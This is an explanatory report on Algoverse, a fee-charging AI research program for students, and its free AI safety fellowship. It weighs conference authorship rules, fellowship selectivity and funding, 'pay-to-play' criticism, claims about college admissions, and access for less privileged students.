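During 2026 the large conferences tightened their rules on submission volume and AI-written text. They were responding to growth across the field, and their announcements don't mention Algoverse. The rules below apply to the conferences' own paper tracks, and workshops can still set different ones. These rules will matter more to Algoverse if it tries to move its students from workshops to the main tracks.

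ICLR went furthest on the number of papers per author. Under its guidelines for the 2027 conference, whose deadline fell in September 2026, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers and rejects any excess at random. The organisers wrote that they found it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully even to 20, and that they had set the limit that high partly to protect junior researchers in big groups. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. Their explanation is the best support for Farid's authorship charge, because the organisers run a major conference and had no particular author in mind.

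Under a second limit, an author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. Qualifying takes at least one earlier publication at a recognised venue. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no such author. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee. Most Algoverse students would presumably fall under this limit on their own. Zhu qualifies through *NovelHopQA*, as do Sharma and O'Brien, so adding any of them to a paper lifts the restriction. If Zhu's name went on every paper, Algoverse could submit only 20, but spreading the teams among its qualified staff would allow many more. ICLR's organisers anticipated this and warned against "gift authorships", in which a qualified researcher lends their name to work they did not contribute to. Algoverse's staff would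 need to do real work on each paper to avoid this.

ICML made it riskier for supervisors to put their name on papers without checking them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that one abusive submission may lead the conference to reject every paper by any of its authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about it. Abuse includes low-quality AI-generated papers and "thinly sliced" ones, meaning many small variations on a theme. If each paper had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules, a leader with 20 papers would have an 18% chance of at least one violation, and a leader with 89 papers would have a 59% chance.

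Two other conferences focused on AI-written text. ICLR (2026) required authors to disclose any use of language models and searched submissions for references to papers that don't exist. In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) to its track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, because detection software indicated that they broke the track's policy on AI use. It requested evidence that people had done a substantial part of the work on another 123.

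IJCAI, another large AI conference, instead began charging authors who submit more than one paper. *Prolific authors and why they’re a problem* expresses doubt that this will deter rich universities and laboratories. It might not deter a company that charges tuition either, since the company could pass the charge on to its students.

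## The free AI safety fellowship and the 2026 argument over paying for research experience

Algoverse's AI Safety Fellowship began in the winter of 2025-26. It neither charges nor pays participants. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists it among the part-time online programs that people can combine with a full-time job. In programs of this type, a few fellows work as a team under a senior researcher, usually for about three months.

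Mikhail, who wrote the guide, sees these programs as a step toward full-time paid fellowships such as MATS, which accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. From anecdotal evidence, he thinks the typical person who gets into a full-time fellowship already has a first-author main-track paper or the equivalent. He expects most people to need several part-time programs in a row to reach that level. Algoverse's paid teams usually don't reach it, since most of their papers have been workshop papers.

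Algoverse does not seem to have published who may apply for the fellowship, how it selects fellows, how many it takes or who mentors them. That winter, its home page, program page and staff page did not mention the fellowship. The three safety specialists on the staff page (Sunishchal Dev, Shi Feng and Callum McDougall) would be obvious mentors. Dev was once a MATS scholar, and Algoverse credits him with a spotlight paper at the main ICML conference, written while he was at the company. But his biography says only that he mentors "emerging researchers through Algoverse", which could mean the paid program or the fellowship.

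A three-month cohort that started in winter would have finished by about spring 2026, so its fellows have had time to publish. No paper seems to credit the fellowship by name, but this is only weak evidence that they produced nothing. Paid teams list only Algoverse as their affiliation, and if fellows do the same, readers can't tell the two groups' papers apart.

SPAR, the largest program of this type, discloses much more. It publishes its application dates and asks for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. It accepts anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and requires no research experience. It also lists its projects with the mentors' names, so applicants can look up a mentor's earlier work before they commit. For example, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri offered a project on measuring how well AI agents understand their own situation.

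### How selective the fellowship is

Mikhail puts SPAR's acceptance rate at about 20% and describes the other four part-time programs on his list, including Algoverse's, as more selective. He gives figures for only one of the four.

| Program | What distinguishes it | Acceptance figure in the *Roadmap* |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Most participants (more than 200) | About 20% for fall 2025 |
| AI Safety Camp | Oldest and most established | None |
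| Algoverse AI Safety Fellowship | Very new | None |
| Apart Fellowship | Entry through a three-day hackathon | 5-20% of submissions reach a second stage, and 40% of participants there reach the fellowship |
| MARS | Starts with a week in person | None |

Multiplying the rates for Apart's two stages gives roughly 2% to 8%, which supports the ranking in that case. MARS is at least harder to run on a large scale. In Purdue University's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Invitation to apply*, MARS's organisers offer to fly participants to the United Kingdom for the first week and describe more than 20 projects.

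The only evidence for Algoverse is Mikhail's claim. Zhu told the newcomer on LessWrong that the list was accurate, but his own program is on it. A new fellowship may have few places, which would lower its acceptance rate, but it may also attract few applicants.

SPAR's 20% acceptance rate is for people who apply to three to five projects. If the decisions were independent, that would mean a 4% to 7% chance per project. An Algoverse acceptance rate of 10% would therefore be lower than SPAR's rate per person but higher than its rate per project. If Algoverse's fellows apply only once, the rate per person is the fairer comparison.

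### Who pays for it

Zhu says "philanthropic organizations" fund the fellowship, without naming them. Mikhail says one is Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. He doesn't say how he knows or how much it gave. The newcomer searched Coefficient Giving's website and Google for a record of a grant and found nothing.

A grant would fit what the funder does. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists training and mentorship programs among the projects the funder has supported. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing for the same scheme under the new name, invites applications from organisations and individuals. Being eligible doesn't mean that Algoverse received a grant.

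Comparable fellowships have public grant records. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, lists $350,000 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's 2025 summer fellowship and $1,686,290 for a fellowship run by PIBBSS, another AI safety organisation, in *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. SPAR received $13,300 in August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. These amounts vary too widely to estimate the size of any Algoverse grant from them.

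The record may be missing because the funder publishes grants late, since it was still updating SPAR's entry 13 months after the award. The money may also have gone through another organisation, or Mikhail may be mistaken about the source. Algoverse or Coefficient Giving could easily clarify this.

### Whether the paid program is "pay-to-play"

The newcomer objected mainly to the paid program, which looked "pay-to-play" and aimed mostly at high school students. As the newcomer saw it, students paid about $3,000 for a roughly 70% chance of a NeurIPS workshop paper, which sounded like the college admissions industry moving into research.

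The description is partly right. Algoverse also admits undergraduates and working professionals, but eight of the 13 alumni it quotes or profiles on its program page were in high school when they took part. The 70% figure is the success rate of one cohort's teams at any venue, so it doesn't measure a student's chance of getting into a NeurIPS workshop.

"Pay-to-play" describes the course accurately if it means that students pay for a mentor, a team and a place on an author list. Students elsewhere usually have to persuade a researcher to take them on to get these. The charge is unfair if it means that students buy a paper's acceptance, since the fee goes to Algoverse and outside reviewers decide on the papers.

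The newcomer also asked whether paying was normal in AI research. Mikhail replied that every other program in his guide is free and that Algoverse's paid course gave him "off feelings too".

But paying for research experience is common in the market for college applicants. ProPublica reported on Scholar Launch, an online service whose programs start at $3,500, which tells high school students that publication "is the objective" and advertises "publication partners". One student whose parents had enrolled her said a publication was now "kind of a given" for applicants. Algoverse sells to some of the same families, but it submits papers to conferences that it doesn't control and that also judge professional researchers' work. That makes an acceptance more meaningful than one from a journal that partners with the seller.

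Zhu defended the fee by comparing it to tuition for a master's degree. The comparison shows that charging for teaching is ordinary, but a university awards the degree and is responsible for its standard, while Algoverse's students pay for help toward a credential that volunteer reviewers award. The newcomer worried about what happens to that credential when a company sells preparation for it. Zhu agreed that the quality of venues was a problem across the field, but said that Algoverse's papers were a tiny part of it and had met the same bar as everyone else's. He said he would welcome higher standards at workshops and conferences.

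His claim to charge a fraction of what others do holds for only some of Inspirit AI's courses, as with Veritas AI. Inspirit AI's *FAQ* lists individual research mentoring at $5,000 for 25 hours, about one and a half times Algoverse's fee, and $2,500 for 10 hours, which is below it. Algoverse provides more hours than either option, but not one-to-one.

### Admission to Stanford and elsewhere

Algoverse tells applicants that it improves their chances of getting into top universities. Its main example is *Semantic Self-Consistency*, the 2024 workshop paper with four student authors. According to Algoverse, Stanford admitted two of them after they presented it at NeurIPS. According to a footnote, one of the others already had a college place and the fourth lived in Germany, so a reader may well conclude that the success rate was two out of two.

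That is a very selective sample. The two 2024 cohorts had 42 teams, with about 126 to 168 students, and the company chose to feature one of the most successful teams. If 50 of those students applied to Stanford and each had a 4% chance, which is close to the university's overall admission rate, two would get in on average even if Algoverse had no effect. Its students were probably stronger than the typical applicant, which would make the expected number higher. A teenager who spends months on a research project and gets it past reviewers is likely to have good grades and other achievements too.

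The company goes further on its program page, saying that research by one of the two students was cited in OpenAI's PaperBench and that "these achievements helped" him get into Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and Caltech. The workshop acceptance came in autumn 2024, early enough to include in his applications. But OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025, after selective American universities had made most of their decisions. The citation could have helped only if he told them about it beforehand.

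Other alumni make more modest claims, which are easier to believe. A community college student who transferred to Berkeley says the research strengthened his application, and a student at the University of Waterloo says it made internship interviews easier to get. A paper gives an applicant something concrete to discuss. Another alumnus won a $25,000 Davidson Fellowship, which went to 20 of more than 1,200 applicants. Algoverse attributes the award to his research in the program. That link is more direct than the one to Stanford because the judges assessed the research itself.

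Admissions officers have a harder job because few of them can judge a machine learning paper. A columnist for Inside Higher Ed asked whether they can tell a real interest from one a student developed for the application. He suspected that paid research resembled the "side door" of Rick Singer, who ran the bribery scheme that American prosecutors exposed in 2019. But he noted that the programs appear to be legal. The comparison is too harsh for Algoverse, whose students do the work and submit it to independent reviewers.

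Still, the company's descriptions can make the officers' job harder. The company says on its program page that a high school student's two projects "were published" in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*, one with an oral presentation, and gives the location as San Diego. Journals don't hold oral presentations, so the two items are probably abstracts from a medical meeting, which the journal prints in a supplement. Two abstracts would be a real achievement for someone that age, but much less than two full articles.

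Better evidence exists on whether such programs help, though not for Algoverse. The University of Michigan's *From STEM to earn* (2026) describes the first randomised study of how summer science programs affect students' path to and through college. Sarah Cohodes and her coauthors studied programs meant to make science and engineering more diverse. Participants were more likely to enrol at elite colleges and to graduate from them with a related degree. The researchers predicted these gains would raise earnings by 3% to 15%. Because places were assigned at random, ability and family background can't easily explain the difference.

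So a research program could plausibly help some students get into better universities. It is unclear whether the finding carries over to a paid online course with a different mix of students. Algoverse could find out by using a lottery to award some of its scholarships among equally qualified applicants, then comparing where the winners and losers went to college.

### Who gets access

Zhu's best argument is that university laboratories are closed to most people who want to try research, including high school students, people at less prestigious universities and those from unusual backgrounds. He says the few research places at Berkeley went disproportionately to students from privileged families, many of them from private schools such as Harker and Exeter. An online course that anyone can apply to removes the need for a local laboratory or the right contacts, but it charges a fee that the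 same privileged families can most easily pay.

Whether the trade widens access therefore depends on the scholarships. Useful data would include:

- how many students receive aid, and how much of the fee it covers
- family income, or a substitute such as the type of school
- how many admitted students turn down a place because of the cost
- whether students on aid finish and publish as often as the others

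Algoverse doesn't seem to have published any of this. Zhu wrote that he didn't know how best to measure the program's effect across incomes, but was confident it had helped a significant number of the least privileged students.

The individual stories are mixed. The student who transferred to Berkeley said that community colleges offer few such opportunities. But the student with offers from Stanford, Penn and Caltech attended Basis Independent Fremont, a private school in the San Francisco Bay Area, and so came from much the same background as the students Zhu had described at Berkeley.

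Algoverse also limits its scholarships to "exceptional applicants" who can't afford the fee, so a capable but unexceptional student from a poor family may get nothing. UC Irvine School of Medicine runs a three-week online research program for high school students that costs $2,350. Its 2025 scholarships were for students from low-income families at schools in underserved parts of Southern California, and it asked for tax forms. Applicants could tell from those rules whether it was worth applying, but Algoverse doesn't give comparable rules on its program page.

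The fellowship is free, but it may not reach the people Zhu's argument is about, who can't get research experience. If it is as selective as Mikhail says, it may favour applicants who already have some.

### Whether one provider can run both

Zhu also argued that the paid program is good for AI safety because its staff steer many students toward safety topics. The 2025 paper titles support his claim about steering, but the benefit is harder to establish because it depends on how many of those students stay in the field and what they would have done otherwise. The newcomer thought Algoverse boasts of getting people into leading AI companies, but the alumni stories on its home page and program page are about universities, internships and awards, and none describes a job in AI safety.

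Mikhail judges the fellowship separately from the paid course, and he included it because participants pay nothing. This is sensible for applicants, because a free place with a good mentor is worth having and they risk only their time.

The newcomer asked whether doubts about one program should extend to the whole provider, and whether Coefficient Giving was spending its money well. A funder has more reason than an applicant to look at the whole company. The programs share a name, and a respected free fellowship can bring customers to the paid course. For example, a listing meant for the fellowship led the newcomer to the paid program. If the programs also share staff or computing, a grant for one could lower the costs of the other.

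A grant could still be justified if the fellowship trains good safety researchers cheaply, even if it also gives the paid course some free advertising. To judge that, an outsider would need to know the size of the grant, the number of fellows, and what they went on to do. The newcomer asked for documentation of the funder's expectations and the results, but nobody in the thread supplied it.
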